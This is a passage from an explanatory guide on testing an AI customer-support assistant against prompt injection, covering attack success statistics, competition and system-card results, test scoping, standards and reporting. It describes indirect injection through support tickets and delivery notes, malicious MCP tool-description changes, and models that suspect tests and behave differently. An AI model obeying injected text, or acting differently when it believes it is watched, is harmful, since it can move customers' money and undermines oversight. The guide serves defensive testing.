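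A single successful attack proves the flaw exists, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that it doesn't show how often the failure occurs. One refund in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

### Two public competitions

The largest collections of repeated attempts come from public competitions to attack AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one where almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts worked, or about 3.4%. The paper also gives average success rates of 5.7% for direct prompt injection, 27.1% for indirect prompt injection and 12.7% overall. The overall average is nearly four times 3.4%, so the averages must count or weight attempts differently.

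The researchers then ran a subset of the attacks up to 100 times. Within ten tries, the success rate approached 100% for most models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition devoted to indirect attacks. In its 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In each, the attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action without the agent revealing it in its reply. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Gray Swan, which sells this kind of testing, ran the competition, and several of the AI companies involved helped design it.

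Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

These rates don't transfer directly to a service like the shop's. The attackers saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they wanted, unlike a stranger writing a support ticket. But they couldn't send a follow-up message after seeing the agent's response. An attack that worked also counted as a failure if the participant never submitted it for judging.

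### Success by number of attempts

AI developers report on tests of their models in documents called system cards. VentureBeat found in a June 2026 comparison that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published none.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, includes results from a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from an earlier card that used a smaller version of the benchmark.

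| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | Not given | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (smaller version) | 3.1% | Not given | 20.0% |

Most of the other companies' models in the September card had attack success rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. Anthropic chose which results to publish, but Gray Swan ran the tests.

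In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach. We can't tell from a 3.77% rate what will happen on the fifteenth attempt, because that depends on how similar the attempts are.

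### Why the formula and the results disagree

Success rates over repeated attempts usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The next table combines the figures above with a November 2025 result from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a coding test from Anthropic's September card.

| Model | 1 attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
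|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.7% | 67.5% within 200 | Over 99% |

The likely reason is that the success rate varies between scenarios. Suppose a model follows hostile text 9.4% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 4.7%, but no number of attempts will break more than half the scenarios. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by giving each target its own probability of success instead of one p for all.

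Uneven odds are bad for the shop because an attacker can concentrate on whatever works. Suppose the tester writes ten versions of the hostile ticket and tries each one ten times. Nine versions never work and one works 20% of the time. The average rate is 2%, which is within the 2.95% limit, and the test has an 11% chance of missing the flaw. An attacker who finds the working version gets a refund from one ticket in five.

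Repeating the same few tickets also provides less information than the number of attempts suggests. Kaur applies a standard correction, in which m is the number of attempts per version and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their results are:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten attempts per version and a ρ of 0.1, the shop's 100 attempts are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 2.95% to roughly 5.5%. If every repeat of a version gives the same result, ρ is 1, the 100 attempts are equivalent to only ten, and the limit is 26%. Kaur describes the correction as an approximation, but it still gives a tester good reason to use 100 different tickets instead of 100 copies of one, unless the aim is to measure how reliably that one works.

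*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends setting the number of attempts before a test and reporting success at several points up to that number. Otherwise, a tester could stop at whichever number gives the most convenient result. It also recommends that reports state how varied the attempts were and what the testers did after an early success.

### Attackers who learn

A skilled attacker uses each failure to adjust the next attempt, so the attempts aren't independent. Kaur counts a whole campaign of such attempts as one trial. A tester who spends a week on 500 tickets, each based on the response to the last, has recorded one failed campaign, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply with n = 500.

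A good tester's failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a system is acceptable. Its strength depends on how often the same tester would succeed against a weak system and against an acceptable one. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so a failure is nine times as likely if the system is acceptable. If the success rate against the acceptable system were 85% instead, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely, which is weak evidence.

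The shop could estimate the first of these rates by making a deliberately weak copy of its assistant and asking the tester to attack it. If the tester can't get a refund from the copy, failing to get one from the real assistant is very weak evidence that the real assistant is secure.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* similarly explains that its researchers make their attacks as strong as they can, because weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is. One of their methods repeatedly generates attacks, discards the failures and refines the rest. SecurityWeek reports that, in an email scenario, this method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

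Anthropic's September card shows how much a result can depend on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The rates below are for models that reason before answering, without the extra programs Anthropic uses to look for injected instructions.

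| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |

The stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 more than thirtyfold and reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it later attacked, which a stranger couldn't do with the shop's assistant. The 2.7% rate accurately measured the earlier attacker's success, but it would have been a poor forecast of a stronger attacker's.

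A fixed set of attacks can also produce a clean result for a vulnerable model. Dziemian and colleagues tried attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL model on Claude Opus 4.5, and none of them worked. Testing Opus 4.5 with only those attacks would have given it a perfect score, although participants had broken it in 13 scenarios. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

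### What the upper limit covers

The shop's limit of 2.95% applies to tickets like the ones in the test, sent to the same assistant and judged in the same way. It doesn't cover a new style of ticket or hostile text in the courier's tool description. Kaur shows mathematically that a clean test places no upper limit on failures in use unless there is some reason to think the test inputs represent real ones.

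Results for one part of a product may not apply to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200.

The same caution applies to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which is based on attacks succeeding in none of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the attacks could still work in up to 2.3% of similar ones. In a 110-scenario browser test in Anthropic's September card, attacks on Opus 5 worked in seven scenarios without safeguards and in none with them.

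A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models say they suspect a test more often than its other recent models do, which the company says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The shop's tester should therefore avoid obvious clues, such as a customer called "Test User" with an order for one penny. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a related warning that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

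### Look for the refund

The best evidence of a successful attack on the shop is a refund in the payment company's records, because the assistant's reply may be wrong about what happened.

For each attempt, testers should record whether the model received the hostile ticket, whether it requested `issue_refund`, and whether money moved. If the search never returned the ticket, the attempt tested the search function and shouldn't count towards the 100. Anthropic's browser test avoids this problem by using only scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack. If the model requested a refund and the server refused it, the model followed the attacker's instructions but the shop's other defences worked.

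The tester also needs to ask the same question without the hostile ticket. If the assistant still refunds an undamaged kettle, it has a problem, but prompt injection didn't cause it.

Published success rates depend on what counts as a success. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the reply concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the second check, so the published rate was 8.5%. The shop loses £38 whether or not the reply conceals the action, so 16% would be the more relevant figure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes another competition that counted an attack only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's original one.

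Language models used as judges add errors of their own. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests and scored the same answers with several procedures, which gave sharply different success rates. A procedure that looks for refusals, for example, can give a meaningless answer a high score because the answer contains no refusal. The paper's manual check found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests.

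A judge's errors matter most when successful attacks are rare. If the judge detects only 80% of successful attacks, 100 clean verdicts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 3.7%, rather than 2.95%. If it wrongly reports success in 1% of failed attempts, a test with 2,995 attempts will produce about 30 false alarms. Checking the payment records avoids most of these errors.

Tests also differ in how reliably an attack has to work. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts counting attacks that succeed at least once in k attempts with counting only those that succeed every time. Someone committing refund fraud needs an attack to work only once. The stricter count would leave out many real attacks, because many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models.

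### When a result expires

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and safeguards that was tested. If the shop changes its system prompt or switches to a newer model, the 100 clean attempts describe only the old version of its assistant. A newer model can also be easier to attack. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, an older Anthropic model.

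The model's supplier can change the combination without the shop doing anything. When Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer instead. In the same coding test, the older Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 resists the attacks, because the filters may have diverted the most dangerous ones. But an attacker's ticket could trigger the switch to the older model even if a test made up of polite questions never did.

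Default settings can change too. Gray Swan found that some earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had been run with reasoning on, because Anthropic's API had started enabling it by default for newer models and the tests hadn't turned it off. Anthropic corrected the results in its September card.

A result can go out of date even when the product stays the same, because attacks improve. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark to 4.8% in September, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Some of the increase may come from changes in how Gray Swan ran the tests, including the switch to older models.

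*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The shop can more simply save its hostile tickets and rerun them whenever the model, system prompt or a tool description changes. This would show whether an old attack has started working again, but finding new attacks would still require a person or program that can adapt.

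## How should the scope of a test for an AI-backed service be written?

The scope should have a row for every part of the service, including the parts that nobody will attack. Each row should state how testers may attack that part, how many times, what counts as a pass, and who owns it. With such a scope, testers could find all five of the flaws in the kitchen shop's assistant, but they could find at most two if the scope named only the `/chat` endpoint.

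### Legal duties and advice

Most guidance on testing AI services is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes legal cybersecurity duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" and for "high-risk" AI systems. The shop rents its model, so only the duty for high-risk systems could apply to its assistant. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article mentions several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name penetration testing or any other security test, so a company has to decide for itself what evidence would show that its system resists attack.

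The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duty will apply to systems in areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and insurance pricing from 2 December 2027, and to safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2028.

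A support assistant for kitchen goods doesn't appear to belong to any of these areas, even if the shop sells to customers in the EU. An assistant that decided who could buy a cooker in instalments might belong to one, because it would be assessing people's credit. In either case, the shop would have to tell EU customers that they are talking to an AI system, which has been required since August 2026.

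*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is more specific. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Like other standards, it binds a company only if a law or contract requires it, or if the company claims to follow it. Under its definitions, the shop would be both a "system operator", because it runs the assistant, and a "developer", because it built the host.

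| What the standard asks for | Force |
|---|---|
| Test the system before release and before deployment | Requirement |
| Keep an inventory of assets and the connections between them | Requirement |
| Repeat evaluations of a released model that the company intends to use | Requirement |
| Assess the risks of external components | Requirement |
| Consider threats again when a setting changes | Requirement |
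| Log the actions of the system and its users | Requirement |
| Use independent testers with relevant skills | Recommendation |
| Test again after a major update | Recommendation |
| Log changes to system prompts | Recommendation |

The standard doesn't set a minimum number of attempts or list the attacks to try, so the shop could claim to have met the testing requirement with a scan of `/chat` that never reached the model. An assessor might object, but the shop would be better off with a scope that rules out such a scan.

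US guidance is voluntary for private companies. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends controls for internal APIs as well as public ones. The National Security Agency's (NSA) advice on MCP, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), quotes the MCP project's statement that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles", so whoever builds and runs each server has to enforce them. The July version of MCP has since removed sessions, so the NSA's warnings about stolen session identifiers now apply to older servers.

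The Model Context Protocol project's *Security Best Practices* (2025) is written for developers, server operators and security professionals, and describes risks and attacks. It accompanies the November 2025 version of the protocol, so a scope that cites it should give that date.

OWASP has several overlapping guides that would lead to different tests. Its *AI Testing Guide* (2025), published in November, divides tests into four parts: application, model, infrastructure and data. An earlier OWASP guide to red-teaming (2025) instead uses four phases, which cover, in order, the model, its implementation, the whole system, and the system's behaviour in use with people and other agents. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project page now also offers a manual with eight phases. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, the first is planning and scoping, when the team agrees on objectives,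 skills and rules.

The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* guide leaves out conventional penetration testing because other guides cover it. A supplier could therefore follow the guide and never check whether an MCP server requires a login. A contract that calls for a test "in line with OWASP guidance" should name the guide, its version and the parts that apply.

### The parts and their owners

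The scope starts with an inventory. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend recording every API and its owner, including internal APIs and old ones that are still running. Because teams can forget some APIs, they also recommend running scheduled scans and comparing the inventory with live traffic. For MCP, the NSA similarly recommends listing all agents and tools with their versions and scanning regularly for unapproved servers.

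If the shop wrote its list from memory, it might include only `/chat`, the one address it has published. By checking the host's outgoing traffic, it would also find the AI company and both MCP servers. Traffic from its own MCP server would show the order database, the ticket system and the payment company. The list also needs the chat page, the ticket form and every account involved, including the one `read_order` uses to query the database. That account may have permission to read far more than orders.

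The scope should give the model's exact version. The shop should also ask the AI company whether a different model can ever answer in its place, as happens when Anthropic's filters divert a request.

The next step is to mark who owns each part, because the shop can authorise attacks only on its own systems: the chat page, host, ticket form and MCP server. A tester who attacked the courier's server or the payment company's systems with only the shop's permission could be breaking the law. ETSI's standard requires companies to check their external providers but doesn't cover permission to test them. The shop has to get written permission from each provider or leave that provider's systems out of the test.

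Permission to test the rented model is less clear. When testers send it a hostile ticket, they use it through the shop's account, much as a customer would, and don't break into the AI company's computers. But the company's terms may restrict this kind of testing, and its filters could block the account. The scope should cite the term or email that gives permission. The testers should use a separate account so that a block doesn't take the real assistant offline.

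The shop can test its defence against a changed tool description without touching the courier's server. It writes a small MCP server with a tool called `track_parcel`, copies the courier's description, and connects the server to a test copy of the host. After an employee approves the tool, the testers change the description and check whether the host passes the new wording to the model.

The stand-in should sometimes delay its change, because a host that checks descriptions only on the first day would miss a later one. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an application that also used a trusted server for WhatsApp messages. The malicious server gave a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The application then exposed the user's messages.

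### Where an attacker gets in

A list of addresses covers most of the ways an attacker can reach an ordinary API. The scope for the assistant also has to list each place where someone outside the shop can write text that the model will later read.

| Entry point | Who can use it | How the attack arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Any customer | The host sends it to the model |
| Ticket form | Anyone | `search_tickets` returns the ticket |
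| Delivery note on an order | The customer who placed the order | `read_order` returns the note |
| Courier's tool description | The courier, or an intruder on its server | The host sends it to the model with every message |
| Courier's results and error messages | The courier, or an intruder on its server | The client passes them on after a tool call |
| Address of the shop's MCP server | Anyone who finds it | The attacker calls the tools without using the model |

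A customer wrote the delivery note, but it is easy to overlook because it sits in the shop's own database. The model can't distinguish a note to the driver from an instruction to itself. The NSA recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool has already passed a check.

The agency also warns about tools that share a name. If the courier's server added a tool called `read_order`, the host might send customers' order questions to the courier instead of to the shop's own server. Testers can use the stand-in to check for this too.

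For each entry point, the scope should list what the attacker knows and has at the start. For example, a stranger has no account, a customer has a login and some order numbers, and an intruder on the courier's server can read whatever the host sends there. Without this information, one tester may assume the attacker knows the names of the shop's tools, and another may spend two days guessing them.

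### Limits on what the test can do

A successful attack on the assistant moves money, so most of the test should run on a copy of the service with invented customers and the payment company's test mode. Planting hostile tickets in the live system would be dangerous because a real customer's question could bring one up in a search, and the assistant might then pay a real refund weeks after the test ended.

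A copy can differ from the original, though. The cloud platform might require a login for the live MCP server but not for the copy, or the reverse. The scope should therefore allow a few harmless checks on the live server, such as requesting the list of tools without a token and calling `read_order` for an order that the testers placed themselves. It should forbid live calls to `issue_refund`.

Some limits protect the shop from accidents. If testers see a real customer's details, they should stop, keep only what they need as evidence, and call a named person at the shop. The scope should also cap spending, since Chandramouli and Butcher list accidental overuse of AI APIs among the common causes of large, unplanned bills.

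The copy also makes it safe to look for faults that appear without any hostile text. The NSA points out that MCP doesn't guarantee that repeating a request has no further effect. Suppose the connection drops just after `issue_refund` has paid Maya £38 for her kettle, and the client sends the request again. If the tool doesn't detect the repeat, it pays her another £38.

### What counts as a pass

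A pass condition should be specific enough that two people checking it would reach the same answer. "The assistant resists prompt injection" is too vague, because they might disagree about whether an apology that quotes the attacker's instructions counts as a failure. "No refund appears in the payment company's test records" is much less open to dispute.

The conditions should also protect honest customers. An assistant that refused every refund would withstand all the attacks but be useless. The shop's scope therefore includes 50 genuine complaints, of which the assistant must handle at least 48 correctly. The shop chose that threshold, and a company with larger or more urgent refunds might choose a stricter one.

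A company that wants standard wording can cite the numbered requirements in OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which is available in version 1.0. OWASP advises including the version in every citation, because a requirement number without a version refers to the latest text, which can change after the parties sign the contract.

The number of attempts a test needs depends on whether the model is involved. Ordinary code normally gives the same answer each time, so a few direct calls can show whether a tool requires a login. The model's behaviour varies, so the shop's scope sets 300 varied attempts in advance for the main attacks. If none of them works, that is enough to rule out a 1% success rate.

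### The complete scope for the support assistant

The testers have two customer accounts, an employee account for approving tools, and the address of the shop's MCP server. They work on the copy unless a row specifies otherwise.

| Part | Method | Attempts | Pass condition | Owner and permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page | Feed the page prepared replies that contain harmless HTML | 20 replies | The page shows all of them as plain text | Shop |
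| `/chat` | Send messages with no login, with an expired login, and faster than the shop's limit | 10 of each, and one burst | The host refuses them without calling the model | Shop |
| Host and its instructions | As a customer, ask for refunds that break the shop's rules | 300 different messages | No improper refund in the test payment records | Shop |
| Rented model | Send genuine complaints through the host | 50 | At least 48 correct outcomes | AI company; the shop checks its terms |
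| Ticket form and `search_tickets` | Plant hostile tickets, then ask ordinary questions; afterwards, one tester adapts attacks for three days | 300 different tickets that reach the model, and one campaign | No refund that a ticket triggered | Shop |
| Shop's MCP server | Without a login, list the tools and call each one; on the live server, leave out `issue_refund` | 5 of each | The server refuses every request | Shop; it checks the cloud platform's rules |
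| `read_order` | Each test customer asks for the other's orders, directly and through the chat | 10 direct calls and 50 chats | No details of the other customer's orders | Shop |
| `issue_refund` | Repeat a request, ask for more than the price, and name another customer's order | 10 of each | At most one refund, no larger than the price, to the customer who paid | Shop; the payment company provides test mode |
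| Order database | Review what the tools' account can read | 1 review | The account can read only what the tools need | Shop |
| Courier's tool | A stand-in server changes its description or adds a tool with a duplicate name | 10 changes, some after several uses | The host holds each change until an employee approves it | Shop owns the stand-in |
| Courier's real server | None | 0 | Not tested | Courier; no permission |
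| Payment company's systems | None | 0 | Not tested | Payment company; no permission |

The fixed attempts add up to 700 conversations with the assistant. If each conversation needs four calls to the model, as Maya's did, these attempts will make about 2,800 calls, and the three-day campaign will add more. The shop can use this figure to set the spending cap.

A common kind of scope is a single line, such as "the public API at `/chat`". The next table shows which flaws a capable tester could find under that scope and under the one above.

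| Flaw | Scope naming only `/chat` | Complete scope |
|---|---|---|
| `read_order` doesn't check who owns the order | Yes, with two customer accounts | Yes |
| Instructions in a ticket trigger a refund | No: the testers may not use the ticket form | Yes |
| The reply appears as unfiltered HTML | Yes, if the tester views replies on the chat page | Yes |
| The MCP server has no login | No: its address is out of scope | Yes |
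| The courier's tool description changes after approval | No: the testers can't alter a description | Yes, with the stand-in |
| Total | 2 of 5 at most | 5 of 5 |

The comparison makes the longer scope look slightly better than it is, because the example's flaws were known before anyone wrote the table. A real shop doesn't have that knowledge, but it can still write almost all of these rows from the inventory and the list of entry points, without suspecting any particular flaw. The three-day campaign is meant to find attacks that nobody thought to list, though it may miss some.

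A test that could find a flaw might still miss it, because all 300 tickets might use styles of attack that this model resists.

### When to test again

ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat their security tests, but its standard doesn't define "major". The scope should list the events that require a retest, to avoid disputes later.

| Event | What to test again |
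|---|---|
| A new model version, system prompt or safety filter | Direct messages, hostile tickets and genuine complaints |
| A new tool, or wider permissions for an old one | That tool, and any attack that could make the model misuse it |
| A new source of outside text, such as product reviews | Hostile text planted in that source |
| A new version of the MCP software or the host | Logins, ownership checks and the handling of changed descriptions |
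| A published flaw or an incident | The affected part and everything connected to it |
| Six months without any of these | The adaptive campaign, with newer attacks |

A developer may change the system prompt in two minutes and think the change too small to report, which is a good reason to record prompts the same way as code. The shop also needs to detect changes that other companies make. The NSA warns that an approved MCP server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without anyone's consent. For the rented model, the shop can ask for a fixed version and early access to the next one. ETSI recommends that developers provide both.

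Companies with high-risk systems in the EU have another reason to keep such records. According to The Legal 500, a system already on the market before the new duties apply will be subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

### One combined test or several separate ones?

A company can buy one test of the whole service, or separate tests of its API, its MCP servers and its model. Separate tests make it easier to find testers with the right skills. Someone who understands flaws in login tokens may know little about wording a support ticket so that a model follows instructions in it. In HackerOne's survey, far more researchers were learning about prompt injection than about MCP.

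Separate tests are also cheaper to repeat. A program can check the MCP server's login every night for almost nothing, but running 300 conversations with a rented model costs money each time. If the shop changes only its system prompt, it doesn't need to pay for another review of the database account. When a narrow test fails, the developers also usually know where to look for the fault.

Some flaws cross several parts, which is the argument for a combined test. Suppose the shop has added a login and ownership checks, and three suppliers then test one part each. The API tester finds that `/chat` rejects customers who haven't logged in. The MCP tester finds that `issue_refund` pays only the customer who bought the item, and never more than the price. The model tester uses made-up tool results and finds that the model obeys one hostile ticket in 50, a rate that the shop may consider tolerable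 for a chatbot.

All three suppliers could be right, and the shop would still be refunding kettles that aren't broken. None of them was responsible for connecting a form open to anyone with a tool that pays out money. A combined test would follow tickets from the form to the payment records and find that about one in 50 leads to a refund.

Three contracts can also leave gaps that nobody notices. The API supplier may exclude "AI behaviour", the model supplier may exclude "infrastructure", and the MCP supplier may exclude "content from third parties". Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they leave the hostile ticket out of all three tests.

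The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends testing both the model's behaviour in isolation and the agent's complete work. Neither the NSA nor ETSI compares the costs of the two approaches, so the shop has to estimate them from its own list of parts. Most rows in its scope concern a single part, and specialists or automated tools can test those separately. The tests that use hostile tickets or chats about other people's orders have to run on the whole service.

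A service that can move money or reveal private data is probably best tested under one scope that covers every part, even if several suppliers do the work. One supplier should be responsible for attacks that span several parts, and should work last so that it can use the others' findings. For example, if the MCP tester finds that `read_order` doesn't check who owns an order, the last tester can try to make the assistant request a stranger's order. A company that doesn't know how to judge suppliers can start with OWASP's evaluation criteria for AI red-teaming providers and their tools.

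Separate tests of the web page and the model may be enough for a service that only answers questions from public documents. If the model has no tools and no access to private data or customer accounts, those tests would leave few gaps.

### Access to code and logs, or testing from outside

Testing from outside shows what a stranger can do without help. The testers have to find the shop's MCP server themselves, and if they find it in an afternoon, the developers will see that keeping its address secret doesn't protect it. The testers also test the live settings, which may differ from those in the code. The shop doesn't have to share its source code, or logs that may contain customers' details.

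The drawback is that a tester has perhaps two weeks to find the server's address, while a criminal can spend months looking. If the tester doesn't find it, the report will contain nothing about the missing login, and the shop may take that to mean the server is secure.

With the code, a tester can see in minutes that `read_order` never checks who is asking. Logs help most with the model, because the traffic at `/chat` doesn't show ten other exchanges. Logs also show how many attacks reached the model. Suppose the testers plant 300 hostile tickets, but the search returns the ticket only 60% of the time. The model has then read 180 of them, so if no attack succeeds, the test rules out success rates above about 1.65%, not 1%. Someone testing from outside would probably report 1% without knowing that it was wrong. The logs would reveal the problem, and the testers would plant about 500 tickets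 to get 300 valid attempts.

The shop should already have these logs. ETSI requires system operators to record the actions of the system and its users. The NSA recommends logging every call to a tool or model with its exact parameters and the identities involved. If the shop can't give the testers these records, that is itself a finding, because the shop couldn't investigate a real fraud either.

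ETSI recommends independent testers, but this is a weaker reason to withhold the shop's code from them than it may seem. An outside company can read the code without adopting its developers' assumptions, provided it also tests whether the running service behaves as expected from the code.

The shop can get most of the benefits of both approaches by using one after the other. The testers spend the first day or two working from outside, knowing only the shop's name, and write down what they find. They then receive the addresses, code and logs for the rest of the test. Every customer in the copy is invented, so the logs reveal nobody's personal details.

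### What the report must state

The test report should repeat the scope table and add the result of each row: passed, failed, unfinished or not tested. Without these results, "We tested the AI assistant and found no critical flaws" could describe the complete scope above or one afternoon of testing through the chat box. For an unfinished row, the report should give the number of attempts planned and made, and the reason the testers stopped. If they ran out of time after 120 clean tickets instead of 300, the result rules out only attack success rates above about 2.5%, so the report shouldn't record a pass.

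Each result also needs the date and the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and safety filters, so that readers can tell whether the service has changed since the test.

The report should give the full denominator for each percentage. Under the complete scope, the testers reach both addresses that the shop runs and three of its assistant's four real tools. They use a stand-in for the fourth to test how the host handles it, so reporting "four of four tools" would hide the fact that nobody examined the courier's own server. The report should separately give the classes of risk the testers looked for, the list those classes come from, and how many of the shop's twelve rules for the assistant they checked.

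Exclusions belong next to the main result, since many readers won't get as far as an appendix. For each one, the report should say who excluded it, why, and what could go wrong in the untested part. Instead of writing only that "third-party systems were out of scope", the report could tell the shop's managers that the courier refused permission, and that an intruder on the courier's server could read whatever the assistant sends when it tracks a parcel.

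An honest summary for the shop might read as follows:

> None of 300 hostile support tickets that reached the model led to a refund, and neither did three days of attacks by one tester. For tickets similar to these, the success rate is probably below 1%. This result applies to the model and system prompt listed on this page. We did not test the courier's server or the payment company's systems. We tested refunds only on a copy of the service.

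More people will read this summary than the report, so its wording matters. Business customers and insurers often ask whether a company has had a penetration test, and the company usually sends them a short letter instead of the findings. The shop should agree on the letter's wording with its testers when it signs the scope. If the letter leaves out the exclusions, its readers can't know they exist.
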